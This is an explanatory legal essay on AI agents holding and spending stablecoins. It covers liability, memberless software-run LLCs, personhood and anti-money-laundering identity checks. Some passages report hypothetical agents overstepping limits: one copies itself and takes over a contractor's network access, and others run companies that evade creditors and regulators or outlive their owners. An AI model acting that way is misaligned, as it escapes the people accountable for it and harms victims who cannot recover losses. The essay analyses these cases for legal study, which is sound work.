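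Courts have held defendants responsible for simpler systems. The digitalbytes newsletter *Rome's 2000-year-old answer to AI liability* cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case was easy in one respect because nobody doubted whose chatbot it was.

Some claims, such as fraud, are harder to establish. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who sets three agents to work on a start-up without supervision. One scrapes websites, another builds a prototype using ideas from patent databases, and the third writes glowing forecasts for investors. If a human employee had knowingly given the investors false forecasts, they could hold the employer vicariously liable, meaning liable for the employee's wrong. But fraud usually requires someone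 who knew that the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. The founder never read the forecasts, and it is unclear whether a court would find that the software knew anything. Kolt treats agents' lack of legal personality and the difficulty of holding the founder vicariously liable as obstacles.

The investors might still argue that sending out unread forecasts was careless, but that argument fails if the founder took every reasonable precaution. Fagan suggests strict liability, under which the creator pays even without fault. He cites Ayres and Balkin, two law professors who prefer to judge risky software by objective standards rather than by its intent. Strict liability would close most of this gap, but legislators or courts would first have to adopt it for agents.

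Cahill finds further problems in the law of agency. An agent's apparent authority can bind a principal, but only if the principal gave the other side some reason to believe the agent had that authority. If the other side sees only a wallet address, no principal has given it such a reason. The rules on sub-agents don't fit software that starts other software without being asked. Contracts don't yet solve these problems. Cahill surveyed seven sets of terms from services that give access to decentralised finance and wallets, and only one defined "AI Agent" and included language meant to make a human or company responsible for it. The firm advises deployers to assume that they could bear all the consequences of what their agents do, including those they didn't foresee. It also says sellers shouldn't assume that they will always find an identifiable human behind an agent.

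### Which agent did it

A claimant also has to connect the harmful act to the right deployer. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this difficulty with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheaper agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and the agent that approved the connection gave a version number that nobody recognises.

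Arbel and colleagues separate the problem of "thin" identity, which is connecting each action to a human principal, from the problem of "thick" identity, which is telling the agents themselves apart as lasting units with their own goals.

Payments make the thin problem a little easier, because every transfer is signed with a particular key. If seventeen copies of an agent share the key, the signature doesn't show which copy used it, but this hardly matters when they all work for one company. It matters more when agents hire one another. Suppose a buyer's agent asks a research agent for a report, and the research agent pays a third agent for stolen data. The ledger shows that the research agent's address paid, but not whether the buyer's agent asked for stolen data or the research agent chose the supplier by itself. Logs might show this, if someone kept them.

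Arbel and colleagues think thick identity is also necessary, because people can't supervise everything their agents do. They want the law to influence agents directly, for instance by taking away money an agent needs for its goals, which works only if the right agent is penalized. They propose a new kind of company, run by AI systems but owned by identifiable humans. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom they cite as an opponent, holds that the law needs only to divide rights and duties among humans.

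Balkin's view is enough to answer who owns a wallet today, because the possible owners are all humans or their organisations. It is also enough for most lawsuits over a payment, if the claimant can find one of them. A victim who cannot trace the agent to anyone has nobody to sue in contract, negligence or product liability, and can only hope to recover the money still at the address.

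## Companies, trusts and legal personality as owners for an agent's funds

An agent can't own tokens, be sued or pay damages, but a company can, so a developer could form a company around an agent to own its money. Companies normally have humans who own or run them, but Bayern (2014) argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that US law may already allow a company with no humans in it.

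Such an arrangement could be meant to let the agent own the money, or to let people the agent harms recover their losses. Most of the proposals achieve the second aim much better than the first.

### A company that nobody belongs to

Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, imagined a program that stores backups for customers, takes payment in bitcoin and rents its own servers. He also imagined software that runs a network of vending machines and pays people to restock them. A business like this might charge less than its competitors because it doesn't have to make a profit for anyone.

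The plan uses a limited liability company (LLC), a US business form whose owners are called members. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets most of an LLC's internal rules. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC, files the papers with a state and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement that commits it to whatever a particular program decides.
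3. The founder transfers to the LLC the machines the program runs on and any intellectual property in the program.
4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members left.

If the agent had a wallet, the founder would also have to transfer the tokens to the LLC. The LLC would then have legal title to the 100 USDC, while the agent used the key and decided how to spend the money. The agent would still own nothing, but no human could overrule it from inside the company, so it would have most of the practical benefits of ownership.

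The program can be simple, but it needs some way to respond to lawsuits, because a defendant who never answers usually loses by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer in advance and authorize the lawyer only to defend the company.

The withdrawal in step 4 is the contested part. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. New York allows 180 days or whatever other period the operating agreement sets, as Bayern pointed out on Oxford Law Blogs (2019). He reads the 90-day rule as a default that the founder can also change or remove. The model law's list of rules that an operating agreement can't override doesn't include this one. Only one state has to accept this reading, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the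 state where it was formed.

### Scherer's critique and Bayern's replies

The main critic is Matthew Scherer, most fully in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Bayern summarises the critique as relying partly on definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so an LLC that loses its last member would no longer be an LLC. The statute also calls a manager "him or her", which suggests a human being.

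Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute provides for LLCs that temporarily have no members. If an LLC can last 180 days without members, the definition can't determine the longest period allowed. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default time limit for finding one. Companies also routinely manage other companies, so the phrase "him or her" is weak evidence that only humans qualify.

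Scherer's other, stronger objection is that the plan defeats the purpose of the statutes even if it fits their wording, and that courts would reject the result as absurd. Bayern's own example of an LLC without members is a family company whose last parent has died and whose children have thirty days to decide whether to join. The laws that allow an LLC to start without members are mostly meant for companies that lawyers keep ready for a later client. A judge could reasonably conclude that the statutes allow temporary gaps in membership but not a company designed to stay without members permanently.

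Bayern answers that business law has often accepted structures that once looked improper, such as a company with a single owner. He also asks who would bring the case, and when. Suppose an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000 and the neighbours discover that no human is behind the owner. It is hard to say what wrong they have suffered, and undoing the sale could be unfair. Even after dissolution, the company would continue to exist, and could sue and be sued, while someone wound up its affairs, which can take years.

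Neighbours are unlikely to sue, though. An unpaid creditor or a tax authority would have more reason to ask who is behind the company. But a creditor might not want to challenge the structure, since an LLC with property is more useful to sue than a program.

No court appears to have ruled on an LLC that has no members and is run by software, so Scherer and Bayern are both predicting what a court would do.

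Bayern has two fallback designs in case a court requires an LLC to have members. In one, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each LLC then has a member, but neither has a human one. Corporate law usually prevents companies from voting shares they hold in each other, but LLC statutes generally have no such rule.

The other design keeps human members but makes them powerless. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members, requires 990 votes for any decision, and pays 20 of them to vote no every time. No proposal can then get more than 980 votes. Four supporters of the project could achieve nearly the same thing by requiring unanimous consent before anyone interferes with the program.

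Someone harmed by the agent could sue any of these companies and collect from its property. The founder might also have to pay, because an LLC protects its members from the company's debts but not from liability for their own carelessness, such as releasing a dangerous program. Bayern concedes that a selfish developer therefore has little reason to form an LLC. He suggests that legislators could encourage developers to form one by reducing the founder's liability. That would give victims a company to sue but take away the human defendant, who may have more money.

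### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, agrees in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software can control a company without any human, and regards this as a serious danger. LoPucki thinks the possibility extends well beyond LLCs. Bayern had ruled out corporations because their boards must consist of human beings, but LoPucki formed a Delaware corporation whose charter said that it would have no board and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware granted the charter, accepted an annual report that named no director, and still listed the corporation as in good standing in August 2017.

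The experiment shows what a company registry will accept, but a judge might not uphold it. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* takes the more conventional view that corporate managers must be human, while a legal person, such as a company, may manage other kinds of firm. It proposes letting AI systems manage private, noncorporate firms but not corporations.

Bayern saw little risk in memberless companies, because software can already do almost anything with the help of one willing human who owns a company. LoPucki replies that even an unscrupulous human, unlike software, will refuse to do some things and can be threatened with prison.

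Software can also copy itself into new companies. LoPucki found that some jurisdictions form a company within an hour and some charge as little as $70. Suppose ten jurisdictions are each considering a ban on companies run by software, and each ban has a 90% chance of passing. If a program had a company in all ten, one would survive on average. If the decisions were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be 65% (1 − 0.9^10).

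A company also gives software a lawful identity. A program that pretends to be human commits fraud and may be found out, while a company can lawfully sign leases, open bank accounts and send different people to its meetings. LoPucki expects companies run by software to do best in crime, because they are hard to catch and impossible to imprison. LoPucki is describing what such companies could do, and doesn't document harm done by an existing one. But the argument reveals a weakness in the recovery test, because an agent that controlled several companies could move its USDC out of the one being sued. Creditors can often challenge such transfers, but they first have to trace the money.

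LoPucki lists four changes that would be needed: direct regulation of how advanced AI systems are programmed, a ban on companies controlled by software, disclosure of every company's beneficial owners, and automatic international tracing of money. He doubts they would come in time. States compete to sell company charters, and the fees made up 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004.

He was too pessimistic about one of them. He cited an estimate that a disclosure bill had a 1% chance of passing, but Congress passed a disclosure law in 2021. In March 2025, however, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Even a strict disclosure law would be awkward to apply to Bayern's company, which could truthfully report that it had no beneficial owner.

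### Forms that already exist

*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several US states have changed their company laws to accommodate businesses operated entirely through computer code. The best-known laws are Wyoming's, which were written for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that pool tokens and usually make decisions by voting through smart contracts.

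Purpose trusts and foundations are older and don't require code. A purpose trust holds property for a stated aim instead of for named people. A foundation is a legal person with a purpose and a board but no shareholders. The rules for both vary from place to place, so the table gives typical requirements.

| Form | Humans who must sign, manage or be named | Who would own the USDC | What someone harmed could claim |
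|---|---|---|---|
| Bayern's LLC | A founder to sign the papers and a local agent to receive lawsuits; if Bayern is right, no members or managers afterwards | The LLC | The LLC's property, and damages from a careless founder |
| Wyoming DAO LLC | Someone to sign the articles, a registered agent in the state and at least one member, which can be a company | The LLC | The LLC's property |
| Wyoming nonprofit association | At least 100 members, with no public list of their names | The association | The association's property, but usually not the members' |
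| Purpose trust | A person who sets it up, a trustee and usually someone named to enforce it | The trustee, for the stated purpose | The trust property, and sometimes damages from the trustee |
| Foundation | A founder and a board, often with an outside supervisor | The foundation | The foundation's property, and sometimes damages from board members |

These forms all give a victim someone to sue without making the agent the owner, although how much the victim recovers depends on what the owner still has.

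Wyoming's 2021 law treats a DAO as a kind of LLC, whose articles must state that it is a DAO. As first passed, the law let the founders leave management to an algorithm, but only if someone could update the smart contracts, which excluded contracts that no human can change. *Wyoming's DAO Statutes* (2023) describes how the law quickly drew criticism and led to similar bills in other states.

Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the clinic's work on whether an AI could be a DAO's managing member or hold a membership interest. But members of an LLC must be persons. A company controlled by the AI could become a member instead, although this would again raise the questions about Bayern's structure.

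Wyoming added the nonprofit association in 2024. It must have at least 100 members, so it suits a community formed around a token better than a lone agent with a wallet. The association may run a business, but it generally has to use the profits for its nonprofit purpose rather than pay them out to members. If companies count as members, one organiser could reach the minimum more easily by forming many companies cheaply.

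In a trust, a human or company acts as trustee and has legal title to the money. The trustee can let an agent choose the payments but remains answerable for how the money is spent. A purpose trust has no beneficiary to complain, so the founder usually names an enforcer, or a court appoints one. Many US states limit such trusts to 21 years, though some allow them to last indefinitely.

A foundation comes closest to giving an agent's money an owner that no human owns. LoPucki notes that a US nonprofit corporation can also exist without shareholders or members. But humans still run these bodies. The Cayman Islands, a popular home for crypto projects, lets a foundation company have no members, but such a company must still have directors, a licensed secretary and a supervisor. Ordinary law can therefore remove the human owner quite easily, but removing the human managers as well depends on Bayern's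 argument.

### Truth Terminal's foundation

By early 2025, the developer Andy Ayrey was setting up a foundation for the tokens of his bot, Truth Terminal. The foundation would make it much clearer who owns the tokens and would give creditors and tax authorities someone to deal with. It could also outlast Ayrey's interest in the project. But its board could overrule the bot unless the charter prevented it. A charter could require the board to follow the bot's instructions in most cases, though board members would still have their own legal duties.

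Creating the foundation wouldn't settle who owned the gifts. Ayrey could transfer to it only what he owned or had authority to give. He could transfer the $50,000 from Marc Andreessen himself if it was a gift to him, but would need Andreessen's agreement if the gift had failed.

### Making the agent itself a legal person

An agent could own money in its own name if the law made it a person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argues that societies can do this without deciding whether AI systems are conscious. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community assigns to solve practical problems. Lawmakers could give an agent only some of them, such as the duty to pay damages without the right to vote. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that the river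 is conscious.

Leibo and colleagues' main case is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, the victim has no person to hold responsible. They compare such an agent to a ship. Shipowners may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of shell companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. A court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim if the owner doesn't appear. In the same way, a court might seize an agent's working capital or "arrest" its software.

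The comparison with ships supports letting claimants recover money from an agent better than it supports letting the agent own money. A court can sell a ship to pay a debt, but the ship owns nothing and remains somebody's property. An agent could likewise be a defendant without becoming an owner. In 2014, Bayern similarly saw no reason why a court shouldn't allow a suit against software itself if it could enforce the judgment, for instance by seizing the software's private keys.

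Ships are also easier to arrest than agents. A ship has to come into port, where officials can detain it, while an agent can run in several countries at once. An arrested ship is usually worth a lot, so its owner has a reason to appear in court and pay for its release. An ownerless agent has nobody to do this, and its software may be worthless if anyone can copy it.

Leibo and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they argue that an agent must be "addressable", meaning that people can identify it, communicate with it and make it face consequences. Registration with an authority or a cryptographic address might achieve this. A wallet address alone would be a poor choice because it identifies only a key, and the agent could move its money to a new key before a court judgment.

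Lawmakers have mostly opposed legal personhood for AI systems, and Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws against recognising it. Utah's law bars government bodies from granting or recognising such personhood. These laws prevent an agent from owning funds itself, but they may not affect Bayern's structure, in which the legal person is an LLC and the AI only makes the company's decisions. A court in one of these states would have to decide whether recognising the LLC amounted to recognising the AI as a person.

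In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots a legal status as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. In 2020 the Parliament recommended that new liability rules start from the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

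One worry was that manufacturers could escape liability by blaming a machine with no money. This objection is strong, because an agent that earns $12 a week after expenses would need about 80 years to pay a $50,000 judgment, even if it never lost money in another week. A law that made agents persons could require them to carry insurance or keep a reserve, but the insurance would then provide most of the compensation, and lawmakers could require deployers to carry it without making agents persons.

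Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company run by AI systems but owned by identifiable humans. It would own property and be sued in its own name. Every official act would carry a digital certificate unique to the company, and an act without one would not legally count as the company's. An AI manager could give other agents narrow powers under that certificate, such as permission to sign one kind of contract. There would still be a human to sue, since the owners might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

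The A-corp gives victims a good way to recover losses, since they could claim the company's money and sometimes the owners' as well. It gives the agent no more ownership than Bayern's LLC does, and it deliberately keeps the humans that Bayern removes. The A-corp doesn't exist yet, and Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption won't be enough, so legislators would have to require it. A developer who wanted to avoid liability could still run an agent outside the scheme.

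### Agents with no accountable principal

Blycha and colleagues, who propose the compulsory registry of agents, discuss the Multi-Agent Systems Report, which raises this problem. By their account, the Multi-Agent Systems Report observes that current law deals with harm by finding a principal who has obligations and whom a victim can pursue. An agent may have no such principal because someone set it up to act on its own behalf, or because it outlived its principal or became detached from one. The Multi-Agent Systems Report leaves the question of legal personhood for these agents to legal scholars and lawmakers.

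Blycha and colleagues would exclude agents without an identifiable owner, because their registry requires one. A registered agent that lost its principal would lose its authority when its credentials expired or when it went too long without checking in, and registered businesses would then refuse to deal with it. Fagan proposes that whoever captures an untraceable agent should become its owner, which would also avoid the need for legal personhood.

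Exclusion would protect people who haven't yet dealt with the agent, but it would do nothing for someone the agent had already harmed.

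## Where identity checks apply and where they do not

A company formed around an agent has a name, a formation date and a tax number that a bank can check, while the agent has none of these. But the law requires such checks only at certain points, and an agent that pays from a self-hosted wallet encounters few of them. US regulators were most explicit about where checks would and would not apply in a proposal of 22 June 2026 for stablecoin issuers.

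### The proposal for stablecoin issuers

The GENIUS Act became US law on 18 July 2025. It covers payment stablecoins, which are tokens designed for payments that the issuer must redeem for a fixed amount of money. Only approved companies may issue them. The Act makes these issuers financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, and requires them to identify and verify their "account holders".

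*Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) sets out how stablecoin issuers would identify their customers. It is a proposal by four banking regulators and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that administers the Bank Secrecy Act. Before opening an account, an issuer would have to obtain the customer's name, date of birth or formation, physical address and identification number. It would then verify the customer's identity, for example from a driving licence or a company's articles of incorporation, and keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes.

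These duties depend on what counts as an account, which FinCEN defines as a "formal relationship" between a customer and an issuer, set up to provide services such as issuing, redeeming or safeguarding coins. Owning or controlling an issuer's coins doesn't by itself create an account, and neither does activity that involves the issuer only through its smart contract. The second exclusion is essential for agent payments because every USDC transfer on Ethereum or Base runs through Circle's contract. Without it, Circle might have a new customer to identify each time an agent paid for a search.

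The agencies give a practical reason for stopping there. They say a smart contract doesn't supply the information an issuer would need to verify anyone, and a duty to identify every user worldwide would be "nearly impossible" to carry out and could cripple the industry. FinCEN estimates that there are hundreds of millions of payment stablecoin users, but expects no more than 300,000 customers to deal directly with issuers. The median issuer in its sample had only 100 such customers. If there are 300 million users, identifying all of them would take about a thousand times as many checks. Agents would make the job harder, since a program can create a new address for every purchase.

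The proposal isn't final. Its comment period closed on 21 August, and Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) still listed the identification requirements as a proposal on 5 November. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has finalized a rule that covers matters such as reserves and redemption and takes effect on 18 January 2027. Arnold & Porter's *Implementing The GENIUS Act* (2026) explains that this rule leaves Bank Secrecy Act duties to a separate one.

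*FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK* (Keely, 2026) reported on 19 November that regulators had sent rules on stablecoin issuance and money laundering for final approval. FinCEN proposed its general anti-money-laundering rule for issuers in April, separately from the identification rule, so the identification rule is not necessarily close. The law firm Troutman expects a final version in 2027, with compliance due 12 months later. Until then, issuers have the lighter duties of money transmitters.

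### Whether an agent can be a customer

Under the proposal, a customer is usually "a person that opens a new account". FinCEN's regulations define persons as individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts, several other kinds of organisation and "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". An AI agent is none of these today. If a legislature made agents legal persons, the last category would probably cover them without any change to FinCEN's rules. A company run by an agent already counts as a person because it is a company.

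A customer can also be an individual who opens an account for someone who lacks legal capacity, such as a child, or for "an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club". An agent seems to fit the second description, because it isn't a legal person and the proposed definitions don't explain what an entity is. Someone who opens an account for their shopping agent could argue that they are doing what a club's treasurer does.

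The comparison is weak, though, because an agent has no money of its own for anyone to look after. A club's members own money together, and the treasurer opens the account because the group can't. A child can own the money that a parent deposits. If the shopping agent spends the woman's money, the account is hers and she is an ordinary customer.

Both readings make the woman the customer, so the choice between them rarely matters. If a company opens an account for its agent, the company is the customer because it counts as a person. Neither definition covers software that opens an account without acting for any person or company. Such an agent would also fail the identity check, and an issuer that followed the rule would have to turn it away.

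This is an inference from words written for people and their organisations. Neither the proposed definitions nor the agencies' questions to the public about them mention AI agents, and the proposal closely follows a bank rule from 2003.

No regulator appears to have said whether an AI agent can be a customer. However, at a hearing on 2 September 2026, members of the House Financial Services Committee pressed Circle on the identity controls needed when software starts a payment, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money*. Circle's Heath Tarbert told them that agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock.

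### Following 50 USDC

Suppose a company buys 50 USDC on a US exchange and sends it to its agent's self-hosted wallet. The agent spends it all on 5,000 database searches at one cent each, and the seller turns the tokens into dollars.

**The purchase.** An exchange of this kind is usually a money transmitter, a business that accepts money or a substitute for money and passes it to another person or place. Money transmitters don't need the formal identification programme that banks have, but they do need procedures to verify customers' identities. For transfers over $3,000, they must also collect identifying details and sometimes verify them. A 50 USDC purchase is far below that amount, but the exchange already checked the company's identity when the company opened its account.

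When a customer withdraws a larger sum from an exchange to another financial firm, the exchange must pass the customer's details to that firm. A self-hosted wallet has no firm to receive them, and US rules don't generally require the exchange to find out who controls the address. In December 2020 FinCEN proposed that firms record the names and addresses of people who received larger transfers at self-hosted wallets, but it never adopted the rule.

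FinCEN's examples of activity outside the issuer's duty include one close to an agent buying searches, in which an individual pays a vendor from a self-hosted wallet. The same applies when an agent pays, because Circle is still involved only through its contract. The seller also has no duty under the Bank Secrecy Act to identify its buyers, because it sells data, not financial services. Even if some intermediary counted as a money transmitter, the $3,000 rule would have little effect, because it applies to individual transfers. An agent could buy 300,000 searches for a total of $3,000 without making any payment larger than a cent.

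The seller can cash out the tokens by selling them on an exchange, which will have identified the seller as a customer, or by returning them to Circle, if Circle accepts such small redemptions. Most large issuers set financial requirements that keep ordinary holders from redeeming directly. According to FinCEN, a direct redemption could open an account even if the seller had never dealt with the issuer.

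| Step | Who has to identify whom today | What the proposal would change |
|---|---|---|
| The company buys 50 USDC | The exchange identifies the company | Nothing |
| The exchange sends it to the agent's wallet | The exchange already knows the company; nobody has to identify who controls the wallet | Nothing |
| The agent buys 5,000 searches | Nobody, unless an intermediary controls the money | Nothing |
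| The seller sells the tokens on an exchange | The exchange identifies the seller | Nothing |
| The seller redeems them with the issuer | The issuer identifies the seller under its own procedures | The issuer would need the seller's name, date of birth or formation, address and identification number, if the redemption opens an account |

Commenters disagree about whether someone who redeems stablecoins once should count as an account holder. a16z's *Request for Comment on Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) argues that they shouldn't, comparing them to someone who cashes a cashier's check at a bank. Notabene's *Response to the Joint Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) wants the rule to state that they do. a16z invests in stablecoin issuers, and Notabene runs a network through which financial firms exchange identity information about crypto transfers.

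a16z's version would make little difference to an agent without an owner. The issuer would have to pay the dollars into a bank account, and a bank would already have identified that account's holder. The agent would do better to spend its USDC than to redeem it.

In this example, firms have identified the company at one end and the seller at the other. An investigator could connect them through the exchange's records. But if the agent had earned its 50 USDC from other agents, its wallet might have no direct link to an exchange. Tokens can pass between self-hosted wallets any number of times without an identity check until someone wants to exchange them for dollars.

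### Who counts as a money transmitter

An intermediary would have duties during the agent's purchases if it counted as a money transmitter. Under FinCEN's May 2019 guidance on virtual currency businesses, this depends largely on control. For wallets, the factors are who owns the money, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment network, and whether the provider has total independent control of the money.

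An exchange that keeps customers' tokens and moves them on request is a money transmitter under this test. A company that only supplies wallet software is not, because its users control their own keys. The guidance also covers wallets that need two keys to make a payment. A provider that only adds a second key to the owner's is not a money transmitter, since it can't make payments alone.

Circle's Agent Wallets resemble this last case, as long as Circle cannot access the user's share of the key. Coinbase's Agentic Wallets are harder to classify, because the whole key sits inside Coinbase's sealed hardware. Coinbase lacks independent control if it cannot make that hardware sign without an order from the user or the agent, but it may have that control if its engineers could change the program to allow this. The user's right to export the key supports the view that Coinbase lacks independent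 control but doesn't prove it, since customers can also withdraw tokens from an ordinary exchange. FinCEN doesn't appear to have ruled on either product.

The proposal for issuers could matter more to Circle than the 2019 test. The proposal's list of services that may form an account includes safeguarding the "private keys of payment stablecoins". Circle issues USDC and also keeps a share of the key to each Agent Wallet. If regulators treated keeping a share as safeguarding the key, and the company that issues USDC provided the service, each wallet could become an account, and an email address would no longer be enough to open one. Coinbase doesn't issue USDC, so the rule wouldn't affect its similar wallet in the same way. This reading of the proposal is also an inference.

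Facilitators have a good argument that they are not money transmitters, because in x402's basic payment they never hold the buyer's money. Under FinCEN's rules, a business that only provides delivery, communication or network access services to money transmitters is not itself a money transmitter. Notabene reads FinCEN's 2019 guidance as also excluding suppliers of communications and software tools, provided they don't accept and transmit value themselves.

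A facilitator that collected buyers' money in its own wallet and paid sellers at the end of the day would probably be a money transmitter. It couldn't easily use the exemption for payment processors. FinCEN limits that exemption to businesses that settle payments through systems open only to regulated financial institutions, but anyone can use a public blockchain.

The GENIUS Act also has a category of "digital asset service providers" that includes businesses that transfer digital assets to third parties. Notabene worries that examiners might apply this category to companies that only pass on information about a transfer, and asks the agencies to rule that out. A facilitator is more likely to fall in this category than Notabene's own messaging service, because it submits the transaction that moves the tokens. The proposal exempts blockchain validators and developers of self-custody software,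 but doesn't mention facilitators.

The agent's operator is usually a customer of these services. A company whose agent spends the company's own money on its own purchases isn't transmitting money for anyone else. An operator that takes money from other people may be transmitting it for them. FinCEN exempts businesses that transmit money only as an integral part of selling something else, which may cover a travel company that accepts a traveller's money and has its agent pay a hotel. A developer whose agent will pay anyone the user chooses has a weaker claim to the exemption, because moving the money is most of the service.

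The 2019 guidance also covers software that transmits money by itself. It compares decentralised applications to cryptocurrency cash machines and states that the definition of a money transmitter can apply to the application, its owners or operators, or both. This is probably the closest FinCEN has come to giving software duties of its own. But a program can't register with FinCEN or pay a fine, so FinCEN would have to enforce the rules against a person.

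### The people behind a company customer

When a company opens a bank account, the bank normally has to confirm that the company exists and find out which people are behind it. FinCEN's beneficial-ownership rule requires the bank to identify every individual who owns at least 25% of the company, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. Securities brokers and some other firms have the same duty. Money transmitters don't, although many exchanges ask about owners anyway. In 2025, Treasury exempted US companies from a separate duty to report their owners to the government.

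FinCEN notes that the beneficial-ownership rule uses the identification rules' definition of an account. Someone who only holds stablecoins has no account with the issuer, so they wouldn't face an ownership check either.

The ownership half of the check is easy to avoid. It covers only people who own at least 25% of the company, so five people with 20% each don't have to be named. Bayern's design with 1,000 paid members would have no owner near the threshold, and his LLC without members would have no owner at all. But the other half always requires the company to name one individual who runs it. A company whose operating agreement gives every decision to a program has nobody to name. The founder could give their own name, but that answer would be false if they had withdrawn.

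The proposal for stablecoin issuers has a related fallback for companies that an issuer can't verify through documents or other sources. The issuer must have procedures that cover when to gather information about individuals with authority or control over the account. A company that only an agent directs may have no such individual. The issuer must also set out when it will refuse or close an account because it can't establish who the customer is. Bayern's company might therefore hold legal title to an agent's USDC but be unable to turn it into dollars.

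### Whether checks should follow every transfer

Faridi (2026), in *Bank Policy Institute (BPI) Calls For Broader Identity Checks For Stablecoin Trading*, reports that the institute and another banking group, The Clearing House Association, asked the agencies to extend identification rules beyond issuers. The American Bankers Association (ABA) wants to remove the "formal relationship" test. Banks have a commercial reason to ask for wider checks, because they compete with stablecoins for deposits and already carry out full identity checks themselves. Stricter rules for exchanges would affect the first and last steps of the 50 USDC example, but not the agent's 5,000 purchases.

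Notabene and a16z both oppose extending the issuer's duty. They point out that Congress required issuers to verify account holders "with" the issuer, not everyone who holds a coin. This statutory argument is strong and would leave a much broader final rule open to legal challenge.

Notabene also argues that a firm can demand identification when it can withhold something a person wants until they comply. Once tokens are in circulation, the issuer is not a party to the transfers and has nothing to withhold. USDC works this way today, but a stablecoin doesn't have to. An issuer can already block particular addresses, and it could write a contract that rejected transfers from unverified ones. People would then need permission to receive the token.

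Notabene would rather have exchanges and other intermediaries do identity checks. Firms on its network have blocked more than $757 million in transfers because the recipient's details failed verification. This works when a firm handles at least one end of a transfer, but there may be no such firm when an agent's self-hosted wallet pays a seller's self-hosted wallet.

Netki's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) contains the proposal that would affect agents most directly. Netki sells identity verification and states that it would profit from the recommendation. It argues that sanctions lists mainly name people, while anyone can create a new wallet instantly, so lists of forbidden addresses are always out of date. It wants people to verify their identity once and then present a digital credential with each transfer, so that the issuer wouldn't have to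 open an account for every holder.

Netki also argues that checks have to come before payment, because a stablecoin transfer is final as soon as it happens. Banks often have a day or more to examine a card payment before it settles, while an x402 seller has only seconds.

This plan is difficult to apply to agents. Netki says a credential must be tied to whoever presents it, and warns that a genuine credential used by the wrong person defeats every later cryptographic check. It considers biometric comparison necessary to prevent this. But an agent that presents its owner's credential is not the person the credential describes, and the owner can't repeat a biometric check 5,000 times. The system would need credentials made for delegation, such as the private ones Skyfire issues, but those don't reliably show who is directing the agent when it pays.

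### Europe and the Financial Action Task Force

The European Union requires more of exchanges. Since 30 December 2024, its rules have required crypto firms to collect information about the sender and recipient of every transfer they handle, of any amount. If the other end is a self-hosted wallet, the firm gets this information from its own customer. For transfers of more than €1,000, it must also assess whether the customer owns or controls that wallet.

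An EU exchange would therefore have to record a recipient for the 50 USDC that the company sends to its agent. The company would presumably name itself, which would give investigators a record linking it to the address. If the company sent 2,000 USDC, it might also have to prove that it controls the address, for example by signing a message with the wallet's key. An agent with the only copy of that key could produce the signature, but the signature wouldn't show that the company could make the agent do anything else.

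The EU rules don't cover transfers between people when no crypto firm takes part, so the agent's 5,000 payments would usually fall outside them. The rules might apply if the seller gave an exchange's deposit address as its x402 payment address. The exchange would then receive each payment from a self-hosted wallet and need the payer's details, which x402's basic payment doesn't include. The seller could avoid this by collecting the payments in its own wallet and depositing the total once.

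From 10 July 2027, another EU regulation bans banks and crypto firms from keeping anonymous accounts. It doesn't ban self-hosted wallets, and it exempts companies that supply wallets but can't access or control them. A developer's agent could still create a key and receive USDC. It is less clear whether the ban covers the email-only wallets. EU law defines custody as safeguarding or controlling clients' crypto-assets or the means of access to them, including private keys. That may be broader than FinCEN's test of total independent control. If a European regulator decided that Coinbase or Circle controlled the keys, a wallet opened with only an email address would look very much like an anonymous account.

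The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the standards against money laundering that most countries follow. Under its October 2021 guidance, those standards don't cover transfers between self-hosted wallets when no regulated business is involved. The FATF asks countries to assess the risk of such transfers and allows them to respond, such as by restricting regulated firms' dealings with self-hosted wallets. It is now working on Recommendation 16, which sets out the details that must accompany a payment. In August 2026, Notabene commented on draft guidance for that recommendation and asked the FATF to confirm that firms need not recheck each other's customers. Such guidance has most effect when a regulated firm sends or receives the details.

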